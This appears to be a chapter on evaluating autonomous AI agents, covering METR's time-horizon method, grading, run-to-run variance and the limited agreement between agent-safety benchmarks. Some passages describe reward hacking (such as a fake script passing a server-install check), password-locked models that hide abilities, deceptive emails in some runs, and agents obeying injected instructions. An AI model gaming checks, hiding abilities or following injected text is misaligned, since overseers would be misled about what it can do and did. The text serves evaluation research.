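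Evaluators can also test their own methods on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the evaluators can't bring out the ability without the password, they shouldn't be confident that they would uncover an ability that a model hides on its own.

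## Scoring attempts and expressing difficulty in human time

Once an agent has made its best attempt, evaluators must decide whether it succeeded. That is easy if the task was to find a password and hard if it was to write a business plan. Evaluators can have a program check the result, give partial credit for steps along the way, or ask a person or another model to judge. Each method has its own errors, which carry over into every figure evaluators calculate from the scores, including the best-known, METR's time horizon.

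### Checking the result with a program

Suppose an agent has to install a language model on a new server. A program can score the attempt afterwards by connecting to the server, sending a question and checking that an answer comes back. The check takes seconds, costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) scored all 170 tasks automatically.

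But a program checks only what its author thought of. An agent could pass the server check with a ten-line script that returns a fixed sentence, without installing any model. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to test. The author could have the program ask unpredictable questions, but the agent could then forward each question to the original model and return its answers. A program can also fail an agent that did the job. If the program looks for the new model at one network address and the agent used another, a working installation scores zero.

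An agent that passes an automated test without cheating may still have produced unacceptable work. SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark, runs automated tests on an agent's code. According to a news summary, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the software's maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it.

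Code quality matters less for some autonomy risks than for ordinary software work, because a copy of an agent that runs on badly written code is still running. But quality starts to matter if the agent has to maintain that code for months.

### Partial credit

Evaluators can divide the server task into milestones, such as opening an account, renting the server, copying the weights, starting the model and getting a reply from it. An agent that reaches four of the five may be one small improvement away from success, and a pass/fail score would hide this.

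An average milestone score can also hide whether an agent is able to finish the task. Suppose one agent always reaches the first four of five milestones but never gets a reply, while another completes everything in 80% of its runs and achieves nothing in the rest. Both average 80%, but only the second can install a copy of itself. Evaluators should therefore report the completion rate alongside the average. Milestones are also based on a particular route, so an agent that finds a server it can use without an account loses a point for skipping that step, even though its plan is better.

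Some tasks are scored on a continuous scale. In one task that Kwa and colleagues used, the agent has to speed up a program for testing trading strategies, ideally by a factor of 30. They converted such scores to pass or fail using thresholds based on human performance. In most cases the agent had to reach the target given to the human testers. For a set of eight-hour machine learning tasks, it had to match the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. An agent that falls just short of the threshold gets a zero, the same as one that did nothing.

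### Human and model graders

People can judge results that no program can check. In one of METR's newer tasks, models had to design an evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. But expert graders are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. They may also score fluent writing too high, or score work too low when they know an AI wrote it. Evaluators can reduce bias and inconsistency by hiding who wrote each answer and having two people grade it separately.

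A model can grade thousands of runs overnight, so large projects such as SurvAIval rely on one. But model graders seem to be weakest on the tasks that are hardest to score with a program. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments. A model grader may also accept an agent's false claim that the work is done if it is given only the agent's closing message, so it should also be given the files and accounts that the agent left behind.

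When success is rare, even a small rate of false passes can greatly inflate an agent's score. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50 of 1,000 runs, and the model grading them recognises every success but wrongly passes 5% of the failures. It will pass about 98 runs, nearly half of them wrongly, which almost doubles the agent's score even though the grader is right about 95% of the time. Evaluators can catch this by having people grade a sample of the runs that the grader passed.

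### Broken tasks and reward hacks

A task can have flaws that nobody notices until many agents have attempted it. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks, changed the definitions of 40 more, and changed only the estimated human time for another 13. METR says the removed and modified tasks generally had confusing descriptions, were easy to reward-hack, or had scoring errors.

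So up to about a third of the tasks had a fault serious enough to fix, even though the suite's makers had already tried most of the tasks on people. METR gives no separate count for reward hacking. Confusing tasks make agents look worse and hackable ones make them look better, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

METR looks for reward hacks after every evaluation:

1. Language models and keyword searches go through the transcripts and flag suspicious runs. Staff flag others by hand.
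2. Several human reviewers check the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores.
3. The corrected scores go into the analysis.

This division of labour is sensible because people can't carefully read a thousand long transcripts, and a keyword search can't distinguish cheating from an unusual but legitimate solution. Reviewers will still miss hacks that nothing flagged, but they can estimate how many by reading a random sample of unflagged passes. If they found hacks in 2 of 100, they should expect about 20 in every 1,000 unflagged passes.

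It isn't obvious how to score a run in which the agent exploited a loophole. Counting it as a failure is reasonable because the agent didn't do the task, but the agent might have been able to do it without the loophole. Counting it as a success would credit the agent with an ability it never demonstrated. The best solution is to close the loophole and repeat the run, but evaluators may not have time before a model's release.

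### How the time horizon works

A score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the tasks were. Kwa and colleagues proposed measuring an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person takes. Their tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours.

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out which of four files is a shell script |
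| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a trading program much faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor |

To get the human times, METR paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. They had about five years of experience on average and generally got the same instructions and tools as the agents. The original study used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

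For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For two attempts, this is the square root of the product of their times, so one hour and four hours give two hours. This keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. Where METR has no usable human time, it uses an estimate.

Each agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

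P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

- P is the predicted probability that the agent completes the task.
- t is the time the task takes a skilled person.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon, in the same units as t.
- b is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- exp is the exponential function, and log₂ is the logarithm to base 2, which counts doublings. For example, log₂ 8 is 3 because 8 is 1 doubled three times.

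The difference between the two logarithms is the number of doublings between the task's length and the agent's horizon. When t equals h, the difference is zero and P is 1/2, which is why h is called the 50% horizon.

Suppose h is 4 hours and b is 0.8. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so P = 1/(1 + exp(−1.6)), or about 83%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, so P = 1/(1 + exp(1.6)), or about 17%. Each time the task's length doubles, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by about 55%.

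Evaluators can use the same curve to find the horizon for any other success rate. Solving for t gives t = h × 2^(−ln(P/(1 − P))/b), where ln is the natural logarithm. For P = 0.8, ln 4 is about 1.39, and dividing by b = 0.8 gives 1.73. The 80% horizon is then 4 hours × 2^(−1.73), or about 72 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found larger gaps in practice, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

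METR fits h and b by finding the values that make the agent's actual successes and failures most likely. Many tasks come in families of similar tasks, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones.

### Results up to November 2026

Kwa and colleagues estimated that GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds and o3 (2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. Over those six years, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. More recent progress looks faster. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023.

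*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing roughly tenfold per year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

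The 2025 study extrapolated its trend to predict a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting at 27 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 167 hours around September 2027. This is only arithmetic, but it shows how much the predicted date depends on the doubling time.

Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations that models had designed useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". These accounts don't fully agree, but the best designs were apparently close to usable. METR has only a few judgement tasks, so it can't say how fast models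 are improving at them.

This gap may come partly from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results as it practises, works best when a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the same might not be true of work that is harder to check. Models have therefore probably improved most on the tasks that are easiest to score, and a suite made up of those tasks will make general progress look faster than it is.

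### Is a task that takes longer really harder?

The horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. In METR's formula, difficulty rises by the same amount each time human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty rise at different rates for tasks of different lengths, and checked the predictions on tasks they had left out of the fit.

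Human time predicted difficulty for AI well overall, but tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours took a much larger one. The two jumps look the same on METR's chart because both are tenfold.

This is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions about the progress of models around the time of GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes. It matters much less for the strongest models in the data, for which the different methods gave nearly the same curves. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend either. They calculated an ability score for each model without converting difficulty back into human time, and once rescaled, the scores were almost identical to METR's chart. The chart may therefore measure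 ability well even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

They also warn that the relation could bend again for tasks longer than those in the suite. Nobody can check this without building such tasks, because the formula describes the data without explaining why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and compared its curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves produced similar rankings and similar horizons, so a good fit is weak evidence for either account of how agents fail.

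### How long do the tasks take people?

The human times are imprecise, even when a horizon is reported as "11 hours 59 minutes". In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts take a time within a factor of about three of the task's true length. When staff estimated the time instead, 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of four.

METR has had to rely on such estimates more as tasks have become longer. Estimates covered 21 of the 169 tasks in the original study and 29% of the 228 tasks in the later suite. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in that suite that were supposed to take eight hours or more. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November 2026 suite are estimates too. Long tasks are hard to time because three people's attempts at a 40-hour task take 120 hours of skilled work, and some of those attempts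 may fail.

Random errors in the recorded times inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times METR overestimated, just as the highest scores in an exam include some lucky ones. METR's attempt to correct for this lowered those horizons by about 30%, but any correction from zero to 60% was plausible.

METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates human times, which, by contrast, makes tasks look shorter. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks. If two people finish a task in two hours and two others give up after six, the recorded time is two hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failures into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. These increases may be too large, because people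 sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to a task's length.

How long a task takes also depends on how well the person knows the project. On a small set of real problems in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of work by someone who knows the project.

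The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every recorded time were twice the true one, every horizon would double but the rate of growth would stay the same. Giving harder tasks to stronger professionals could still distort the trend, because METR would then have underestimated the human times for the longest tasks relative to the short ones.

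### Modelling choices and saturation

By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model METR had tested, was solving most of the suite. Few hard tasks remained to show the limit of its ability, so the estimate of its time horizon depended heavily on how METR analysed the data.

In one experiment, METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although this only improved the model's scores, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The formula assigns almost no probability to a strong model failing a trivial task, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task. Removing those failures allowed the curve to be steeper.

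Until March 2026, METR's software also mistakenly included an extra term that favoured flatter curves. Removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The table below lists other changes that METR and ErnestScribbler tried.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Use a different reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |
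| Correct for random errors in human times | About 30% lower for the strongest models, but very uncertain |
| Take failed human attempts into account | 28% to 47% higher |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, and usually within 10% for other models |

The last row shows how much a handful of tasks can affect a model's time horizon. Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on a few public machine learning tasks, and excluding the public tasks lowered its horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7. High scores on public tasks can mean that a model saw the tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR considered the scores legitimate.

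METR replies to concerns about modelling that estimates from reasonable alternative models generally stay within the confidence intervals it already publishes. That is true, but the intervals are very wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that range covers about 13 months of progress. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

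In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing suite. The harder tasks in the November update are meant to address this, but new tasks can change the trend as well as extend it. When METR enlarged its suite in January, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models hadn't changed.

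Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her first prediction, but METR measured it on different and harder tasks, so it doesn't show which forecast was better.

### Benchmarks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes during the task or a mistake uses up a limited resource. Among tasks of similar length, agents did worse on the messier ones, so messiness lowered their time horizon. But they had improved about as quickly on messy tasks as on clean ones.

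Data from AI companies' own work suggest a larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with estimates on METR's scale. It gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The corresponding METR-style estimates were roughly nine hours (33 times longer) and six hours (41 times longer).

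Those longer figures in Naam's comparison are estimates extrapolated from another index of AI ability to METR's scale, not METR's own measurements. The companies may also have measured tasks by how long their own engineers would take, in which case the gap between maintainers' and contractors' times could account for a good part of the difference. Still, OpenAI reports that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. An evaluator shouldn't assume that an agent with a nine-hour horizon can take over a day of someone's job.

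### What a horizon says about acting alone

A 27-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, measured by how long they take people. People often misread it as meaning that the agent can work unattended for 27 hours. METR notes that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent can also run for much longer than its horizon if the work consists of many short jobs. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Running a simulated vending machine for a year falls between many short tasks and one long one, since most decisions are short but an early mistake can affect everything after it.

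A long horizon is still some evidence that an agent can keep a project going. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. An agent that couldn't recover from mistakes would do badly at this. Kwa and colleagues examined failed runs and found that 12 of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4 came from repeating the same unsuccessful action, compared with only 2 of 32 for the later model o1. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 cases, compared with 8 for GPT-4. o1's failures were on harder tasks, so the comparison is somewhat biased against it.

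Operating without supervision also requires much higher reliability than 50%. In the worked example, the agent with a 4-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of about four and a half minutes. That number is an extrapolation, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. Broken tasks would also ruin the measurement, because even a perfect agent would score 98% if 2% of the tasks were impossible.

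On the other hand, an agent's horizon may not limit the size of the projects it can complete. Cotra points out that people usually divide a month's work into smaller pieces, and that very few tasks need one person to hold everything in mind for a year. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could plan and assign work while others carried it out. She doubts that this would work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months. Even so, evaluators can't treat a one-week horizon as proof that an agent couldn't sustain a year-long operation.

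The part of METR's suite most relevant to replication is the ordinary technical work of configuring machines, repairing software and getting programs to run. An agent with a long horizon on these tasks is more likely to be able to install a copy of itself on a server. The horizon is much weaker evidence of whether the agent could pay for the server, because METR's software tasks don't require it to find customers or deal with setbacks such as a bank closing its account. Models that do well on long software tasks still lost money in Andon Labs' test of real businesses.

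Evaluators could time people on resource acquisition tasks and calculate a separate time horizon for those tasks, but they would first have to check that human time predicts whether models succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier METR study that found only a weak relation between the two for questions about videos, and another study that found the same across a broad range of paid work. Human time is probably a poor predictor for identity checks too. A person with a passport and a phone can often pass one in a few minutes, but every model AISI tested in early 2025 failed its version.

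## How much results vary between attempts and between scenarios

An agent that succeeds on 6 of 12 scenarios today might succeed on 7 tomorrow, with no change to the agent or the scenarios. On 12 different scenarios of the same kind, it might succeed on 3 or 9. Repeating the original 12 reduces the effect of chance within each scenario, but not the effect of which scenarios the evaluator happened to build.

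### Repeated attempts at the same scenario

Some of the variation comes from the model, which normally picks each token partly at random. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. They ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and randomness setting through the whole benchmark ten times each, for 60,000 task attempts in total. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

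Setting the randomness to zero, which should make the model always pick the most likely token, didn't make the scores any steadier. Tiny rounding differences in the computers that run the model can still change which token it picks. In one example, two runs at this setting were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with a plan to search for a piece of code and the other with a plan to check the source. One run went straight to a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole folder and succeeded.

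Scores vary less between attempts on a large benchmark because good and bad luck on single tasks largely cancels out. The model DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in one scaffold, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1.5 points. On 12 tasks of similar difficulty, the standard deviation would be about 10 points. Tests of autonomy are usually much smaller than SWE-bench Verified. Li and colleagues count 86 tasks in RepliBench, for instance.

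Luck matters most when a test has only one scenario. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of scaffold and model 52 times. Results typically varied more between runs of the same pairing than between the averages of the six pairings. A comparison based on three runs of each put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and reliably telling the scaffolds apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. In the simulated businesses, evaluators typically gave each model three to five runs, so small differences in rank on such tests mean very little, though GPT-6.1 Sol's lead in AutoVend was large.

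Variation is sometimes less of a problem. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, repeated the full test three times for two models and found standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points, with no change in the models' ranking. When the judge model scored the same transcripts three times, the standard deviations were 0.8 to 0.95 points, so the judge also added noticeable noise.

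Behaviour can also vary between attempts when scores are stable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed pass/fail test gives the same score to runs that reached the result in very different ways. If an agent sends a deceptive email in one run out of ten and still completes the task, the pass rate won't show it.

An agent that has to keep itself running needs to be consistent, because it can't fail often. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task of two benchmarks. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but consistency improved little and remained low. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The study suggests this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways, but the measure may explain part of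 it. Each task gets a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, so an agent that fails every time gets a perfect 1.

### More scenarios or more attempts

Suppose an evaluator builds m scenarios and runs the agent n times on each. If the scenarios are a random sample of their kind and the runs don't affect one another, the variance of the average score is:

Variance = B/m + W/(mn)

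- B is the between-scenario variance, which measures how much the agent's true success rate differs from one scenario to another.
- W is the within-scenario variance, which measures how much results differ between runs of the same scenario.

The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one.

METR's three groups of tasks for GPT-5 (always solved, never solved and sometimes solved) are a realistic example. If the sometimes-solved group has a success rate of 50%, the three success rates are 1, 0 and 0.5, which average 0.5. The squared distances from that average are 0.25, 0.25 and 0, so their mean, B, is 1/6. A run with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0, 0 and 0.25 for the three groups, so the mean variance, W, is 1/12.

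| Scenarios | Runs per scenario | Total runs | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 14.4 |
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 12.1 |
| 12 | unlimited | unlimited | 11.8 |
| 40 | 3 | 120 | 7.0 |
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 4.6 |

Running each of the 12 scenarios ten times barely reduces the error compared with running each once, and even unlimited repeats couldn't bring it below 11.8 points. Spreading the same 120 runs over 120 scenarios reduces it to 4.6 points. This is because, with a fixed number of runs, W/(mn) stays the same however the evaluator divides them, while B/m shrinks with every new scenario.

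Treating all 120 runs as independent gives a standard error of 4.6 points in both cases, which is far too low for the 12-scenario test. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives the correct formula and shows that it favours adding new tasks, but also offers a simpler formula that wrongly treats all runs as independent. A safe method is to average the runs within each scenario, take the standard deviation of those averages, and divide it by the square root of the number of scenarios. This accounts for both kinds of variation without estimating them separately.

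In METR's case, two thirds of the total variance lies between scenarios, since 1/6 is two thirds of 1/6 + 1/12. This share is called the intraclass correlation. Mustahsan and colleagues measured it with 64 runs per question. On GAIA, a test of research and tool use, it ranged from 63% to 77% for GPT-5 with web search, depending on the difficulty level. For the older GPT-4o, it was 30% on the hardest level, where the model succeeded 6.6% of the time.

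One recommendation is to measure an agent's consistency by the share of variance in its results that comes from differences between tasks, and to trust a gain in accuracy only if this share also rises. This is too strict, because the share also depends on the tasks and would be low for any agent if they were all equally difficult. A large, well-measured gain in accuracy is real even if the share falls.

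This share can also easily be overestimated from a few runs. On GAIA's easiest level, GPT-4o's share was 65% with two runs per question and 56% with 64. After only two runs, many questions that the agent gets right half the time look like ones it always or never gets right.

The formula assumes that scenarios are independent. But evaluators often make several variants of one idea, and an agent that fails one variant will probably fail the others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (c − 1)r, where c is the number of trials in a group and r is how strongly their results correlate. RepliBench has 86 tasks, in groups that average 4.3 tasks each. If r were 0.3 (an invented figure), those 86 tasks would provide about as much information as 43 independent ones.

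### Which average the evaluator wants

The large error for 12 scenarios applies if the evaluator wants to estimate how the agent does on scenarios of that kind in general. If only those 12 matter, the choice of scenarios adds no error, so B/m drops out. Ten runs of each then give a standard error of 2.6 points.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy on similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while it remains uncertain which has the higher generalized accuracy. A company choosing an agent for 12 recurring jobs needs benchmark accuracy on those jobs. Evaluators of autonomy-related risk almost always need generalized accuracy,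 because a real agent is very unlikely to encounter the exact bank, server company and error messages used in the test.

Even a large number of scenarios can't support a conclusion about situations unlike any of them. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested their agents' programs on flights from the following year and found that only a third of the improvement remained. All 52 runs of each pairing used data from the same earlier years, so more repeats wouldn't have revealed the drop.

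### When repeats are worth paying for

A new scenario costs more than a repeat run because staff have to build and check it. If building a scenario costs k times as much as one run, the most efficient number of runs per scenario is √(k × W/B), where W is the variance between runs of the same scenario and B is the variance between scenarios. In METR's case W/B is one half, so the most efficient number is five runs if a scenario costs as much as 50 runs, and one if it costs as much as two. METR's six runs per task are reasonable by this standard if its tasks are expensive to build.

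Evaluators also need repeated runs to measure how reliable an agent is on a particular task. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. One run per task would have given only the first figure.

Repeats can also reveal which scenarios are unstable. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, repeated each of 32 test cases five times with a mid-range model. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Staff can read the transcripts of those 16 to learn whether the agent or the environment was unreliable.

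Comparing two agents takes fewer scenarios if both attempt the same ones, because a hard scenario then lowers both scores. Suppose two agents each do 10 runs on 12 scenarios with METR's mix of difficulty. If each agent gets its own set of scenarios, the standard error of the difference between them is about 17 points. If they share a set and find the same scenarios equally hard, it is about 3.7 points. Sharing scenarios requires no extra runs, though the benefit is smaller in practice because real agents have different strengths.

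### What zero successes show

Suppose an agent fails in all of 60 independent runs. Its measured success rate is 0%, but its true rate could be higher. If the true rate is p, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)^60. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. An agent with a higher rate would have had at least a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so evaluators can treat 4.9% as an upper limit with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of this limit.

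Showing that an event is rare takes many runs. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calculates that it takes 29 runs without the event to put its rate below 10%, 299 to put it below 1%, and 2,995 to put it below 0.1%.

An upper limit of 5% on an agent's success rate is not very reassuring if the agent can retry or copy itself. If a thousand copies each tried once, about 50 would succeed at that rate.

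The evaluator can conclude less if the runs share scenarios. Suppose the 60 runs consist of 10 attempts at each of 6 scenarios. In the extreme case, the agent either always or never completes a given scenario, so the repeats add no information and there are effectively only 6 observations. The upper limit on its average success rate across such scenarios is then 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39%. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model for cases between this extreme and fully independent runs. If two thirds of the variance lies between scenarios, as in METR's case, the limit is about 22%. The evaluator can't determine that share from 60 failures, so they have to assume it or estimate it from similar tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeded.

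All 60 runs could also be on one scenario. That would support a limit of 4.9% for that scenario, but none for any other.

*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes that safety engineers who monitor many possible failures have to allow for how many they are monitoring. If an evaluator watches for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in 60 independent runs and sees none, the 95% upper limit on the probability of any one kind is 4.9% per run. To be 95% confident about all 20 together, a simple correction raises the limit for each kind to 9.5%.

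A single genuine success is stronger evidence about capability than many failures, because it shows that the agent can do the task. But a run of failures can be quite informative about how often something happens, provided that the rates being compared are fairly high. Kaur considers 520 independent test prompts that produce no harmful answer. This result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14 if the harm rate must be either 1% or 0.5%, but by only 1.3 if it must be either 0.1% or 0.05%.

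Failures are also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability if the test would have missed the ability anyway. Kaur proposes a positive control, in which evaluators apply the same procedure to a model known to have the ability and measure how often they find it. The "password-locked" models used to check elicitation methods could serve this purpose. Kaur also warns against counting dependent attempts as separate trials. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial.

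### Whether different tests agree

Even a precise score on one test may be a poor predictor of the score on another test with a similar name. The earlier comparison by Li and colleagues is the broadest check so far on tests of agent safety. They catalogued 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour and ran 12 models on four of them. The table gives the rate of unsafe behaviour for three of the models.

| Benchmark | Kind of risk | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Grok 4.20 |
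|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Misuse (carrying out a user's harmful request) | 4% | 6% | 74% |
| AgentDojo | Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in emails or web pages) | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| InjecAgent | Prompt injection | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| ODCV-Bench | Goal misalignment (breaking rules to reach a target) | 24% | 12% | 67% |

The four rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's W of 0.10 (p = 0.94). Unrelated rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time.

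The four benchmarks that Li and colleagues ran don't test autonomy itself, although six of the 40 in the catalogue, including RepliBench, mainly do. Their result therefore can't show whether a model that does well on one replication test would do well on another.

The comparison also had little power to detect agreement. One model didn't finish AgentHarm, so W covers 11 models across four tests. At that size, W has to reach about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.28 between pairs of rankings. The comparison would usually miss weaker agreement. InjecAgent contributed almost nothing, because 10 of the 11 models scored zero on it. Each zero came from only 50 cases, so the models' true rates could still differ by several percentage points.

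GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell for every attack on AgentDojo and none on InjecAgent, although both benchmarks test prompt injection. Grok, the least safe of the 11 models on the other three benchmarks, was the safest on AgentDojo. One would expect this pattern if the AgentDojo scores had been reversed by mistake.

Li and colleagues reply that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones, and that AgentDojo's rankings were consistent across its simulated workplaces. But the rankings would be just as consistent if every score were reversed. Recalculating W from the rounded scores in their table, with a correction for ties, gives about 0.19, still no better than chance. Reversing the AgentDojo scores raises W to about 0.56, which would be significant, although about half of the increase comes from Grok. This doesn't prove that there was a mistake,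 but the finding of no agreement depends heavily on one benchmark, so the raw AgentDojo results are worth checking before relying on it.

### Bad tests or several traits

If the tests really do disagree, some of them could be bad, or safety could consist of several traits that don't go together. For example, an agent that refuses to help a fraudster may still follow instructions hidden in a web page.

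Evaluators can check whether a test is internally consistent by splitting its scenarios into two random halves and seeing whether both halves rank the models the same way. Four of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces pass a similar check, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.92. The check matters because two noisy tests can't correlate closely even if they measure the same thing. The observed correlation will be roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the tests' reliabilities, so two perfectly related traits, each measured with a reliability of 0.5, would show a correlation of only 0.5.

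If each test is consistent, evaluators can compare tests of the same trait that use different methods. Two tests of prompt injection should agree more closely than a test of prompt injection and a test of misuse. When they don't, as with AgentDojo and InjecAgent, the method is probably affecting the scores more than the trait is. If several tests of one trait agree with one another and disagree with several tests of another trait, that is good evidence that the two traits are distinct. Four benchmarks covering three risks are too few to provide that evidence.

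The best check would be to see whether scores predict what agents do outside the test, but Li and colleagues found that nobody has validated these benchmarks against data on real incidents.

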